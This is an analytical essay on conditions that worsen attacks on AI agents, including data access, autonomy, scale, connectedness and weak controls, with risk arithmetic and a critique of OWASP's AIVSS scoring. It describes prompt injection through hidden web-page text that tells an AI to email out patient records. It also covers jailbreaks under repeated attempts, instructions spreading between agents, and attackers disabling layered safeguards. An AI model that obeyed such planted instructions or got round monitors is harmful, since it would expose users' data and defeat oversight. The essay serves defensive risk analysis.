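# Threat exacerbators in AI security: conditions that make attacks more likely or more harmful

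## What counts as a threat exacerbator

A threat exacerbator is a condition that makes an attack on an AI system more likely or more harmful but is not itself an attack. Typical examples are a large number of users, sensitive data that the system can access, and untested safeguards. Such conditions can persist for years without doing any harm until somebody attacks.

Suppose someone hides an instruction in a web page, in white text on a white background, for any AI system reading the page to email everything it can find to a certain address. A public recipe chatbot opens the page while searching for a soup. It holds no private data and cannot send email, so if the trick works, the user gets at most a strange reply. A hospital's assistant opens the same page while checking a drug dose for a doctor. It can read patient records and send messages, so if the trick works, the records leave the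 hospital.

The hidden sentence is a prompt injection, an attack that places instructions in text an AI system reads so that the system obeys the attacker. The person who wrote it is the threat, meaning an actor or event that could harm a system. The attack depends on a vulnerability, a specific flaw that an attack can use. In this case, a language model takes in its operator's instructions and the web page's text as one stream of words and does not reliably keep them apart. A control is a safeguard that prevents, limits or detects an attack. For example, the hospital could require a doctor's approval before any message is sent, or log each record the assistant opens.

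The chatbot and the hospital's assistant share the vulnerability, but the damage differs because the assistant is an AI agent, a system in which a language model plans and takes actions through software tools, and its tools can access patient records. That access is an exacerbator because it raises the severity, which is the size of the harm once an attack has succeeded. It may also raise the likelihood, which is the probability that someone tries an attack and succeeds within a stated period, since more people would make the effort to get patient records than to attack the chatbot. Researchers can seldom observe how often attackers try, so experiments mostly report an attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker reaches the goal.

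Other attacks target the material developers use to build a system. Data poisoning alters training or reference data to change a model's behaviour. As Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid of Intel explain in *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025), even an attacker who can change the training data at will has only indirect influence over the finished model. In training data extraction, an attacker queries a model until its answers reveal pieces of the data it learned from. In a supply-chain compromise, an attacker tampers with a third-party component, such as a ready-made model, a dataset or a software tool, before the victim installs it. Developers use such components because building a model from scratch is very expensive, but they can often see little or nothing of how the supplier made them. Attackers can also combine methods. For example, someone who controls the written description of a single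 tool can use it to inject instructions into a model's input, without being able to read or rewrite the rest of that input.

### Established names for the idea

"Threat exacerbator" is not a standard term, and its originator is unknown. Several better-established terms overlap with it substantially, though no two have exactly the same meaning.

The closest term in computer security is *predisposing condition*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines as a condition of an organisation, a business process or an information system, including its surroundings, that "increases or decreases" the likelihood that a threat event, once initiated, will cause harm. This includes isolation from the internet as well as exposure to it, whereas an exacerbator can only increase the likelihood or harm of an attack. NIST's term also excludes conditions that tempt attackers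 to start an attack, because it applies only once the threat event has begun. And NIST defines the term only by likelihood, which leaves no obvious place for the sensitivity of the hospital's records.

Safety engineers in industries such as oil and aviation use a narrower concept, the escalation factor, which is a condition that makes a safety barrier fail or work less well. Examples include corrosion in a relief valve and a night shift with too few staff. Engineers mark the barriers on a bow-tie diagram, which shows an accident in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Barriers on the left prevent the accident, and those on the right contain it. Weak controls fit the concept of an escalation factor closely, but data sensitivity does not, because it makes a leak worse without weakening any barrier.

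*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, August 2026), a Gradient Institute report for Australia's AI Safety Institute, uses a similar layout for AI agents. Its diagram runs from risk factors through prevention controls to failures, then through recovery controls to consequences. A risk factor is a feature of how an organisation has set up its agents that makes failure more likely but is not itself a failure, and an organisation can have several and still deploy successfully. Of the established terms, this one is closest in structure to the exacerbator, but a failure need not involve an attacker. One risk factor in the report is passing free-form text between agents. In the report's example, which involves no attack, a chatbot forwards a contractor's request to fly to Sydney but leaves out the departure airport. The booking agent assumes that the traveller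 is an executive leaving from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport.

The broadest term is "systemic risk source", from the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models that the Commission published on 10 July 2025. It means any factor that might cause systemic risk, alone or together with others. The chapter lists 14 capabilities, 10 propensities and 13 further sources that concern a model's configuration and setting. CSET (2025), a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies must therefore also consider factors beyond a model's capabilities, such as the degree of human oversight.

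Many of those 13 sources, such as access to tools, the number of users and interactions with other AI systems, are exacerbators under any definition. But the list also includes a model's vulnerability to theft and to the removal of its guardrails, which are flaws, and the number and motivation of malicious actors, which are threats. This mixture is fine for a company that wants a checklist, but less useful to someone who wants to know how much a condition adds to a given attack, because the list doesn't separate conditions from flaws and attackers. The chapter also requires the makers of the most advanced models to consider how others will foreseeably use their models, but it places no duty on a hospital that connects one to its records.

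The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) identifies three features of the environment in which an AI system operates. Criticality is the importance of the systems it touches, access is the resources and channels through which it can affect the world, and permissions are the actions it may take. The report applies these features to loss of control, meaning scenarios in which people can no longer steer or stop an AI system, and not to attacks. Treating them as threat exacerbators seems reasonable, since an attacker who takes over an agent inherits its access and permissions, but this is an inference that needs its own evidence.

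*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes a "state of vulnerability" in which advanced AI systems have, or could get, enough access, permissions and capabilities to cause loss of control once a catalyst appears. "Vulnerability" here means a standing condition, close to an exacerbator, rather than a specific flaw.

### A test, and five conditions

A condition is a threat exacerbator if it makes an attack more likely or more harmful, but does no harm without an attack and isn't necessary for one. A vulnerability doesn't qualify, because the attack that exploits it would be impossible without it.

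Whether a condition counts as a requirement or an exacerbator depends on how one describes the attack. An assistant with no access to records cannot leak them, so access looks like a requirement of the attack "steal the records". But access is an exacerbator of the attack "plant instructions in a web page", which can also succeed against the recipe chatbot. The test is consistent only if one describes attacks by their technique rather than their result.

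Scale counts as a threat exacerbator, but the word covers several quantities. One successful attack can hurt more people when a system has more users, and one flaw is present in more places when the system has more copies. Reid and colleagues note that an organisation running many agents from a single specification can replicate the same flaw across all of them, which has no parallel in a workforce of people who think independently. Bengio and colleagues see the same problem across whole economies, where a few models underlie applications in healthcare, finance and education. Engineers call the result a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several safeguards or systems at once because they share a component.

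Buying models from different developers may help less than hoped. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. These were ordinary mistakes, not ones caused by attackers, so the figure is only suggestive about attacks.

Other kinds of scale are less clear. The attacker controls the number of attack attempts, so the relevant condition of the system is that it doesn't limit them. A larger model or training set could plausibly raise or lower the risk, and no definition can settle which.

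Data sensitivity is how much harm follows if someone exposes or alters the data a system holds or can reach. It easily passes the test for a threat exacerbator. It raises severity by definition, while the claim that it also raises likelihood is empirical and rests on the reasoning that attackers spend in proportion to what they hope to gain. A sample chapter on AI security from No Starch Press describes a criminal network that set up a fake hotel, with a lobby, room service and housekeeping, to reach guests' computers through the Wi-Fi. One guest was the chief executive of a mining company. In 2024, almost a year after the stay, the criminals used the executive's inbox to tell the finance chief to wire them millions of dollars. The hotel probably cost hundreds of thousands. This is a single anecdote about money rather than data, and the target was not an AI system, but it illustrates how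 the prospect of a large gain can attract attackers, which a definition beginning "once initiated" leaves out.

Weak controls are safeguards that are missing, misconfigured or untested against a determined attacker, and they are the hardest of the five conditions to classify. A weakness is a vulnerability, rather than an exacerbator, if the attack needs it to work. If the hospital's record server requires no password and the attacker gets in that way, the missing password is a vulnerability. If the hospital keeps no logs, the break-in is no easier, but the theft goes on for longer before anyone notices, so the missing logs are an exacerbator. Weaknesses in recovery controls, which detect a failure already underway and limit its consequences, will nearly always be exacerbators, while weaknesses in preventive controls can be either.

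Autonomy is how independently an agent acts without human intervention. An agent with low autonomy pauses often for approval, and each pause gives a person a chance to catch an injected instruction. High autonomy does no harm by itself, but it worsens both attacks and accidents, such as the ticket from the wrong airport. Incident counts that combine the two will therefore overstate its role in security. Requiring more approvals does not reliably offset the effects of high autonomy, because people who face too many requests begin to approve them by habit, which Reid and colleagues list as consent fatigue.

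Connectedness refers to the channels through which one system can affect another. These channels make cascades possible, in which a failure in one component causes failures in others that depend on it. A malicious instruction may copy itself from agent to agent through their ordinary messages. An agent without access to certain records may also persuade an agent with access to fetch them, which security engineers call the confused deputy problem. Without these channels, a prompt injection can still succeed, but only against one agent.

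Shadow AI, meaning AI tools that staff use without their organisation's approval or knowledge, is harder to classify. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), which deals with critical infrastructure, traces the risk to legitimate staff and suppliers rather than outside attackers. A nurse who pastes a patient's notes into an unapproved chatbot has already exposed them without any attack, and this direct harm does not make the practice a threat exacerbator. But the practice also helps later attackers, because the hospital's monitoring does not cover the tool and nobody can reconstruct which data went where. The paper adds that each small breach of this kind that passes without consequence makes the next seem normal. An analyst has to count the direct exposure and the help to attackers separately.

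### The redundancy objection

A sceptic could still object that the category is unnecessary, because security analysis already has threats, vulnerabilities, controls and assets, an asset being anything of value that needs protection. A weak control looks like a vulnerability, and data sensitivity is just the value of the asset. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues base their whole method on assets. They distinguish eight types in an AI system, from inputs to model parameters, ask what an attacker could do to each, and call the dataset the most critical and sensitive. They also observe that flaws can worsen one another. For example, an ordinary code-injection flaw may let an attacker carry out a prompt injection that reaches downstream users and agents. If flaws can act as exacerbators, and some exacerbators look like flaws, a separate term may only add confusion.

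The objection is largely right, since an analyst who had listed every asset, flaw, control and connection would have few facts left to classify as exacerbators. The category is still useful because it helps analysts find remedies other than fixing the flaw. This matters especially for prompt injection, because the flaw lies in how language models process text, and a hospital that rents a model cannot repair it. The hospital can, however, give its AI assistant access to fewer records, or block an assistant that reads web pages from sending messages.

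Existing guidance already puts such measures in their own category. OWASP, a security non-profit that also scores "amplification factors" for AI agents, lists data limitation and limits on unwanted behaviour among the general controls in its *AI Security Overview*. It covers input attacks such as prompt injection in a separate section. Reid and colleagues likewise distinguish prevention that addresses a risk factor directly from prevention that interrupts the mechanism through which the factor leads to failure.

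Conventional threat models may also overlook some of these conditions. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI security risk in critical infrastructure, argues that they only partly capture interdependence, control authority, the provenance of data and models, and an organisation's readiness to respond. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues suggest that one reason is that the usual frameworks map a single attack onto a single product, while weaknesses can combine across several infrastructures, parts of which the defender cannot see. Both arguments are conceptual, so they give a reason to look for exacerbators but no estimate of how much risk the usual methods miss.

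The alternative remedies also make a system less useful. A hospital assistant that cannot read records is about as safe as the recipe chatbot, but not much more useful to a doctor. Users, data, autonomy and connections are mostly why organisations deploy AI systems, so an organisation can rarely remove these conditions entirely and has to decide how much of each to accept. To decide well, it needs to know how much each condition adds to the risk and whether two together add more than the sum of their separate effects.

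## The arithmetic of likelihood, loss and spread

Conditions that affect different stages of an attack multiply each other's effects, so two together usually add more than the sum of what each adds alone. The simplest model with this property is a product of three numbers:

expected loss = attempts × success rate × loss per success

Security analysts know a fuller version as FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk). The Open Group's *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT), Version 3.0.1*, the industry standard for the method, defines risk as the probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss. Frequency depends on how often attackers act and on the probability that they succeed. In FAIR, this probability is called "vulnerability", a word that elsewhere means a specific flaw. How often attackers act depends on how often they come across the system and whether they think an attack is worth the effort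 and the risk of getting caught. Sensitive data therefore affects both the number of attempts and the loss from each success. FAIR also includes "loss factors", such as the sensitivity and number of the records at stake, which are treated as multipliers. These are similar to threat exacerbators but cover only severity.

Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a year on the hospital's assistant, 0.1% succeed, and each success costs $10,000. The table shows what happens when conditions worsen one at a time and then all together.

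| Change | Attempts a year | Success rate | Loss per success | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0.1% | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Ten times the attempts | 10,000 | 0.1% | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Five times the success rate | 1,000 | 0.5% | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| Ten times the loss | 1,000 | 0.1% | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| All three | 10,000 | 0.5% | $100,000 | $5,000,000 |

The three changes together multiply the expected loss by 500. An analyst who studied each change alone and added up the increases would predict a loss of $230,000, only 23 times the baseline. The value of a control also depends on the other conditions. Halving the success rate saves $5,000 a year in the first row and $2.5 million in the last.

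The Open Group assumes that the factors are statistically independent, which is doubtful when attackers can choose their targets. If one system faces 100 attempts a year with $1,000 at stake per success, and another faces 1,900 attempts with $19,000 at stake, the averages are 1,000 attempts and $10,000. With one attempt in 1,000 succeeding, applying the formula to these averages gives an expected annual loss of $10,000 per system. Calculating each system's loss separately and then averaging gives $18,100, because most of the attempts target the system with more at stake. Using averages can also overestimate the loss if organisations guard their most sensitive data best and attacks on it succeed less often.

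An average also doesn't show how unevenly losses are distributed. Most losses from information systems are small and a few are enormous, a pattern that statisticians call a fat tail. If 99% of successful attacks cost $100 and 1% cost $1 million, the average is about $10,000. But a hospital that suffers one successful attack a year has a 90% chance of going ten years without a loss above $100, in which case it could conclude from its own records that the risk is trivial.

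### Repeated attempts

For some harms, only the first successful attack matters much. Once a hospital's records are public, for example, stealing them again adds little harm. The useful quantity for such harms is the probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds.

If each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability p, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.1%, the probability of at least one success is about 10% after 100 attempts, 63% after 1,000 and more than 99.99% after 10,000.

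In *monoculture on the back of the envelope* (December 2005), the security specialist Dan Geer applied the same formula to the users in a company where one infected computer can infect all the rest. With 5,000 employees, the company has a 50% chance of a general infection if each employee's risk is 1 in 7,200. With 100,000 employees, a risk of 1 in 144,000 each is enough. More users can therefore raise both the likelihood and the severity of an infection if one person's mistake exposes everyone.

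Real attempts are rarely independent. The formula overstates the danger when the same unknown fact affects the outcome of many attempts. Suppose 10% of systems have a flaw that lets each attempt succeed 1% of the time, and attempts on the other 90% always fail. The average success rate is still 0.1%, so the formula predicts that attackers will breach 63% of systems after 1,000 attempts on each. They actually breach only about 10%.

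Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found a milder form of this pattern in data on jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model answer requests that its developer trained it to refuse. For a single harmful request, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. The average of this chance over many requests shrinks far more slowly, because attempts on a few of the requests almost never succeed, and those requests dominate the average.

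*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a forecasting method. It assumes that success rates vary across requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. The share of requests still unanswered after N attempts then shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α), where a small α means that many requests have success rates near zero. If half the requests are unanswered after 100 attempts, α = 0.4 implies that 20% will still be unanswered after 1,000, compared with 0.1% if every request had the same success rate. When Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the result of 1,000, their average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a naive forecast. They also found that an attack method with a lower success rate on the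 first attempt can overtake another by the fifteenth, so a test that allows only one attempt may misjudge which method is more dangerous.

The formula understates the chance of a successful attack when attackers learn from their failures. If p starts at 0.1% and doubles after every 100 attempts, the chance of a success within 500 attempts is about 96%, compared with 39% if p stays constant. Defenders learn too, and a hospital that blocks an account after several suspicious requests lowers that chance.

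### Safeguards that fail together

Defenders rely on the same multiplication when they stack controls. Suppose the hospital filters web pages for hidden instructions, has a second model review the assistant's proposed actions, and requires approval for outgoing messages. If each control misses 10% of attacks and they fail independently, an attack gets past all three 0.1% of the time. Now suppose all three depend on one administrator account, and there is a 5% chance that the attacker can use it to switch them off. The probability that all three fail rises to 5% + (95% × 0.1%), or about 5.1%, which is about 51 times as high. Adding a fourth such control would reduce it only to 5.01%, while halving the 5% chance would reduce it to 2.6%.

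*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives a more extreme example with ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the techniques are independent, they all fail together once in ten billion cases. If they are perfectly correlated, they all fail together 10% of the time, and nine add nothing. In a theoretical comparison of seven methods for making AI systems behave as intended, Dung and Mai tentatively concluded that the methods share many of the conditions in which they fail.

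Researchers have measured whether separately written programs fail independently, though only for ordinary software errors. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities write the same missile-launch program without communicating. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million test inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Most of the errors came from weaknesses in the specification, which choosing a different model cannot remove. Majority voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387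 to 131.

Redundancy tends to help less when the copies come from the same model. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming problems. Groups of five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and groups from a single model achieved less than 30%. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that ten forecasting agents running on one model were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. The usual formula for this equivalent number is N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ), where N is the number of agents and ρ is the correlation between two agents' errors. At the measured ρ of 0.68, even an unlimited number of agents would be worth less than 1.5 independent forecasters.

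Reid and colleagues cite a finding that when two different models both err, they agree 60% of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) puts the rate for random guessing at a third. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs, so the problem may grow as models improve.

None of these experiments involved an attacker. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and diversity in security*, argue that probability models of this kind are valid for security too, but the numbers probably change. An attacker looks for shared weaknesses instead of hitting them by chance, so independence measured on ordinary errors is likely to make a set of controls look stronger than it is.

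### The monoculture argument

*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), the best-known version of the shared-fault argument, warned that nearly all personal computers ran Microsoft Windows and so had the same flaws. It argued that spare computers protect against random breakdowns, but that only using different kinds of computer limits an attack that can reach every machine. A trade association that had long opposed Microsoft's dominance published the report, though the association's introduction stated that the views were the seven authors' own.

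Schneier (2010), one of the seven, later found three problems with the argument in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*. First, computers with the same operating system still differ in their settings, networks and antivirus software; the Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Second, diversity is expensive, and one system secured by experts may be safer than two managed by less skilled staff. Third, two or three varieties give little of the protection that a natural population gets from millions. Dave Aucsmith also made the cost argument in *Monoculture*, his exchange with Geer (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003), noting that airlines standardise their fleets even though one design defect could ground every plane.

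Running two operating systems instead of one makes a disaster rarer and a partial failure more common. Suppose 10,000 machines run one operating system, and each year there is a 5% chance of an attack that disables all of them. The expected loss is 500 machines a year. If the owner splits the machines equally between two systems with independent 5% risks, the expected loss is still 500, but the chance of losing everything falls from 5% to 0.25%, and the chance of losing at least half rises from 5% to 9.75%. This diversity is worth paying for when losing everything is much more than twice as bad as losing half, as with a country's hospitals. It is harmful when a breach of either system exposes the same records, because the attacker then has two systems to try.

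### When one breach causes others

The calculation changes again if an attack can spread by itself. Geer described a cascade as an attack that turns each victim into an attacker. Let R be the average number of further systems that each compromised system compromises. One initial breach leads to an average of R others, and those lead to R² more, so the expected total is S = 1 + R + R² + … If R is below 1, multiplying S by R gives the same series without its first term, so S − RS = 1 and S = 1/(1 − R).

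This total grows slowly at first and then very fast, from 2 when R is 0.5 to 10 when R is 0.9 and 100 when R is 0.99. Suppose each AI agent sends messages to ten others, and a malicious instruction takes hold in 5% of the agents it reaches. R is then 10 × 5%, or 0.5. If the organisation connects each agent to 18 others, R becomes 0.9. This 80% increase in connections makes the expected outbreak five times as large, although the flaw in each agent is the same.

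When R is above 1, the series has no finite sum and large outbreaks are possible but not certain. If the number of new victims per compromised system follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent chance events, an outbreak with R = 1.5 dies out on its own about 42% of the time. The formula assumes an endless supply of new targets that are all alike. In a real network, R falls as attackers run out of targets or staff disconnect machines, and one agent with hundreds of connections can start an outbreak that could not be predicted from the average.

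Spread is a second and stronger argument against monoculture. If an attack works on only one model and agents contact each other at random, R is proportional to that model's share of the agents. An attack with R = 2 when every agent uses the same model has R = 0.9 when 45% do, which is too low to sustain it. Diversity then reduces the expected loss as well as the chance of losing everything. Geer cites work by Sean Gorman that found outcomes got sharply worse when one platform reached 43% of communicating computers. The threshold depends on the number of contacts and the success rate, so there is no reason to expect the same figure for AI agents.

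### Normal accidents and the reply

To calculate R or the probability of a shared fault, an analyst must know how the parts of a system affect one another. *Normal Accidents*, by the sociologist Charles Perrow, argues that in some systems nobody knows this. Perrow developed his theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In what he called an interactively complex system, parts affect each other in ways that the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot see at the time. In a tightly coupled system, one event follows another with little time or slack for anyone to step in. If a system has both properties, a small failure can spread before the operators know what the problem is, and their response may make it worse. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, not because they are frequent.

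Perrow doubted that more safeguards would solve the problem, since each one adds complexity. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. In the layered-controls example, a fourth independent control reduces the chance of total failure from 0.1% to 0.01%. But if it also introduces a fault that disables all four controls, and the probability of that fault is above about 0.09%, the hospital is better off with three. For a monitoring tool with permission to read and change everything, the probability of such a fault could easily be higher than that.

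Researchers including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Karl Weick studied organisations that run hazardous operations with few accidents, and developed a more hopeful view known as high-reliability theory. They hold that a well-designed organisation can make up for human weaknesses through training, backup, attention to small errors, and authority for whoever notices a problem first. In Scott Sagan's description, quoted in *High reliability organizations* (2019), they do not naively believe that people can behave with perfect rationality. Perrow himself accepted that better organisation and technical fixes had made air traffic control less complex and less tightly coupled.

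The dispute is hard to settle with accident records. A long run without a disaster could mean that an organisation is well managed or that it has been lucky, and researchers who pick organisations for their good records will find good management whether or not it caused those records. John Carroll of MIT and his co-authors argue that the two schools have failed to address each other's arguments, partly because they did not distinguish reliability from safety. The distinction matters for AI agents because an agent that carries out every instruction it reads is highly reliable, and that reliability makes it vulnerable to prompt injection.

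### Where the inputs come from

These models can show how a loss changes when a condition changes, but they can't supply the real number of attempts, success rate, shared-fault probability or R. Errors in these inputs also multiply. If an analyst knows each of the three inputs to the first formula only to within a factor of three, a calculated loss of $10,000 could actually be anywhere from about $370 to $270,000.

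Even experts can miss a tenfold error. In a 2005 essay, Geer estimated what share of the world's computers were infected. He took an estimate that attackers captured 30,000 computers a day, and assumed that each stayed infected for 100 days and that the world had 200 million computers. That makes 3 million infected computers, or 1.5%, but Geer lost track of a zero and printed 15%. He said the figure felt high, then defended it with an anecdote about spyware at a defence contractor.

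Testing can narrow the range of plausible success rates, but not when the rates are very small. If n independent attempts all fail, a true success rate of up to about 3/n is still plausible at the usual 95% confidence level. A tester needs about 3,000 failed attempts to support a claim that the rate is no higher than 0.1%, and 30 billion to support Dung and Mai's one in ten billion. Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They added that experiments cannot establish that separately written programs fail independently at such low rates, the assumption that makes those rates look achievable. The problem is harder in security, because 3,000 failed attempts by one tester are weak evidence about how an attacker with a new method would fare.

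The frequency of shared faults is hard to estimate even where records are unusually good. The US nuclear regulator has a database of failures in redundant equipment, which analysts use to calculate how often one cause disables several components. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that for one class of pump failure, two pumps failed together in about 1% of failures overall but 3.5% of those with an environmental cause. Such events fell from 33 a year in 1997–2001 to about 3 a year in 2017–2020. The decline is good for safety, but it leaves analysts with so little data that they may need a new method.

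The Open Group acknowledges that data on rare events and loss sizes is scarce, and warns against tools whose results look more precise than their inputs. Where records are missing, FAIR lets analysts use calibrated estimates, which are ranges given by people who have practised matching their confidence to how often they are right.

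## Expert judgement and scoring systems

Calibrated estimates take practice, and organisations that deploy AI agents often want something quicker. Several groups of specialists have turned their judgement about threat exacerbators into scores and rankings that others can apply. The most explicit attempt is AIVSS, a scoring system for AI agents from the security non-profit OWASP. Huang (2026) announced the latest version, v0.8, on 19 March 2026 in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*.

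AIVSS builds on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard way to rate the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10. OWASP argues that CVSS scores are too low for flaws in agents, for the same reason that a hidden instruction does more harm through the hospital's assistant than through the recipe chatbot.

### How AIVSS works

An assessor rates the agent on ten "risk amplification factors", giving each a 0 if absent, 0.5 if partly present and 1 if fully present. The table shows the criteria for the lowest and highest ratings, with plausible ratings for the recipe chatbot and the hospital's assistant.

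| Factor | Rated 0 | Rated 1 | Recipe chatbot | Hospital assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | Acts without approval in live or critical systems | 0 | 1 |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Broad and powerful, such as control of databases | 0 | 1 |
| Language | Takes only structured inputs | Plain-language prompts drive plans and actions | 0.5 | 1 |
| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Broad signals from its surroundings drive decisions | 0 | 1 |
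| Non-determinism | Same input, same output | Varies widely, with weak guardrails | 0.5 | 1 |
| Opacity | Staff can trace every decision | Nobody can trace why it acted | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Persistence | No memory | Long-term memory across sessions | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Identity | One fixed account | Takes on different roles or permissions as it runs | 0 | 0.5 |
| Multi-agent | Works alone | Complex coordination with other agents | 0 | 0.5 |
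| Self-modification | Fixed configuration | Can change its tools, or write and run code | 0 | 0 |
| **Factor sum** | | | **2** | **7** |

The assessor then calculates an uplift, which OWASP calls the Agentic AI Risk Score (AARS):

AARS = (10 − CVSS) × (Factor_Sum / 10) × ThM

The first bracket is the gap between the flaw's CVSS score and the maximum of 10, and the factor sum determines how much of that gap the uplift fills. The threat multiplier (ThM) is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 (the default) if someone has published a working demonstration, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. OWASP sets the default this high because prompt injections are often written in ordinary language, so attackers can easily reuse published examples.

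The final score adds the uplift to the CVSS score and adjusts for safeguards:

AIVSS = (CVSS + AARS) × mitigation factor

The mitigation factor is 1 if safeguards are absent or ineffective, 0.83 if they are incomplete or untested against realistic attacks, and 0.67 if they are strong and reliably enforced. Assessors use 1 unless they can show that the safeguards work. A score of 9 or more is Critical, 7 to 8.9 is High, 4 to 6.9 is Medium, and anything lower is Low.

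Suppose the chatbot and the hospital's assistant share a flaw with a CVSS score of 5.0, and ThM is 0.97. The chatbot's uplift is 5 × 0.2 × 0.97, or 0.97, which gives a final score of 6.0. The assistant's uplift is 5 × 0.7 × 0.97, or about 3.4, which gives 8.4. Strong mitigation would reduce the assistant's score to 5.6.

When the uplift is much larger than the CVSS score, OWASP advises organisations to constrain the deployment instead of concentrating on the flaw. They can give the agent less autonomy, fewer tools or a shorter memory, or have people supervise it more closely. In one of OWASP's ten worked examples, an attacker gradually shifts an online assistant's goals until its answers become inaccurate. The flaw's CVSS score is only 2.1, but a factor sum of 6.5 raises the final score to 7.1. OWASP adds that patching such a flaw without constraining the agent will not materially reduce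 the score.

That last claim follows from the formula, not from empirical evidence. With a factor sum of 6.5, lowering the CVSS score by one point lowers the final score by only 0.37, and even a trivial flaw with a CVSS score of 0.1 would score 6.3. In the expected-loss formula, by contrast, an attack that almost never succeeds causes almost no loss, however powerful the agent is. If a patch removes a flaw completely, the flaw no longer needs a score. The advice is still sensible for prompt injection, which the organisation usually can't patch.

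### Problems with the arithmetic

All ten factors have equal weight, which is hard to justify. The online assistant in OWASP's example has no tools and can do little except give bad answers, yet it has the same factor sum as an agent whose tampered software library lets an attacker take over the host computer. Their final scores, 7.1 and 9.7, differ only because their CVSS scores do. OWASP also lists which factors matter most for each type of risk, such as autonomy, tools and language for tool misuse, but the formula does not use this list. A simple sum also cannot represent factors that depend on one another. Autonomy matters much less in an agent with no tools, but a full rating for autonomy always adds 1 to the sum.

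The ratings are also ordinal, which means they rank levels without measuring the distance between them. Nobody has shown that the step from 0 to 0.5 is as large as the step from 0.5 to 1, but adding the ratings treats them as equal. Suppose one agent has six partial ratings and another has three full ones, giving both a factor sum of 3. The first agent would look more dangerous if a partial rating counted as 0.7, which would raise its sum to 4.2, and safer if it counted as 0.3, which would lower its sum to 1.8.

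OWASP acknowledges that final scores are not evenly spaced measurements, and tells users not to average them and to treat two scores in the same band as equivalent. This is good advice, but the formula itself still adds ratings that have the same problem, and a single debatable rating can change a score's band. OWASP gives the online assistant a full 1 for self-modification because the assistant updates its own goals. Under OWASP's own criteria, an agent that can change only its prompts or settings gets 0.5, which seems to describe the assistant at least as well. That rating would lower the score from 7.1 to 6.7 and move it from High to Medium.

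Another problem is that the uplift shrinks as the flaw gets worse. A factor sum of 6.5 adds 5.0 points to a flaw with a CVSS score of 2.1 but only 0.4 points to one that scores 9.3. Any scale that stops at 10 has to compress the largest risks, but here the compression removes much of the information. The flaws in OWASP's ten examples have CVSS scores from 2.1 to 9.4, spread over all four severity bands. Their AIVSS scores run from 7.1 to 10.0, and seven of the ten are Critical. Amplification changes the order of these examples only by breaking one tie and reversing one pair, although OWASP says it can significantly reshuffle findings.

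OWASP also treats safeguards inconsistently. It describes the CVSS score as a "risk floor" to which agents' capabilities can only add. But the mitigation factor, which can be as low as 0.67, multiplies the whole total, so strong mitigation brings the recipe chatbot down to 4.0, a full point below that floor. With strong mitigation, even the worst possible flaw scores no more than 6.7, which is rated Medium. The factor also can't cut a score by more than a third, even though a rule that blocks all messages to outside addresses might stop one kind of theft almost completely. OWASP justifies this limit by saying that agents behave in ways no tested safeguard can fully account for. It calls the number provisional and plans to revise it once organisations report how well their mitigations work.

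The score misses some important conditions and may count others twice. The number of users is not among the ten factors, so a flaw gets the same score in an agent with a hundred users as in one with a hundred million. Data sensitivity affects the score only through the CVSS impact ratings, which are none, low or high. An assessor could reasonably give the same "high" rating to the theft of one hospital ward's records and the theft of a whole country's. Tool access and multi-agent interaction may count twice, because OWASP tells assessors to include in the CVSS score every system that a compromised agent could reach through its tools and other agents, and assessors then rate both factors separately.

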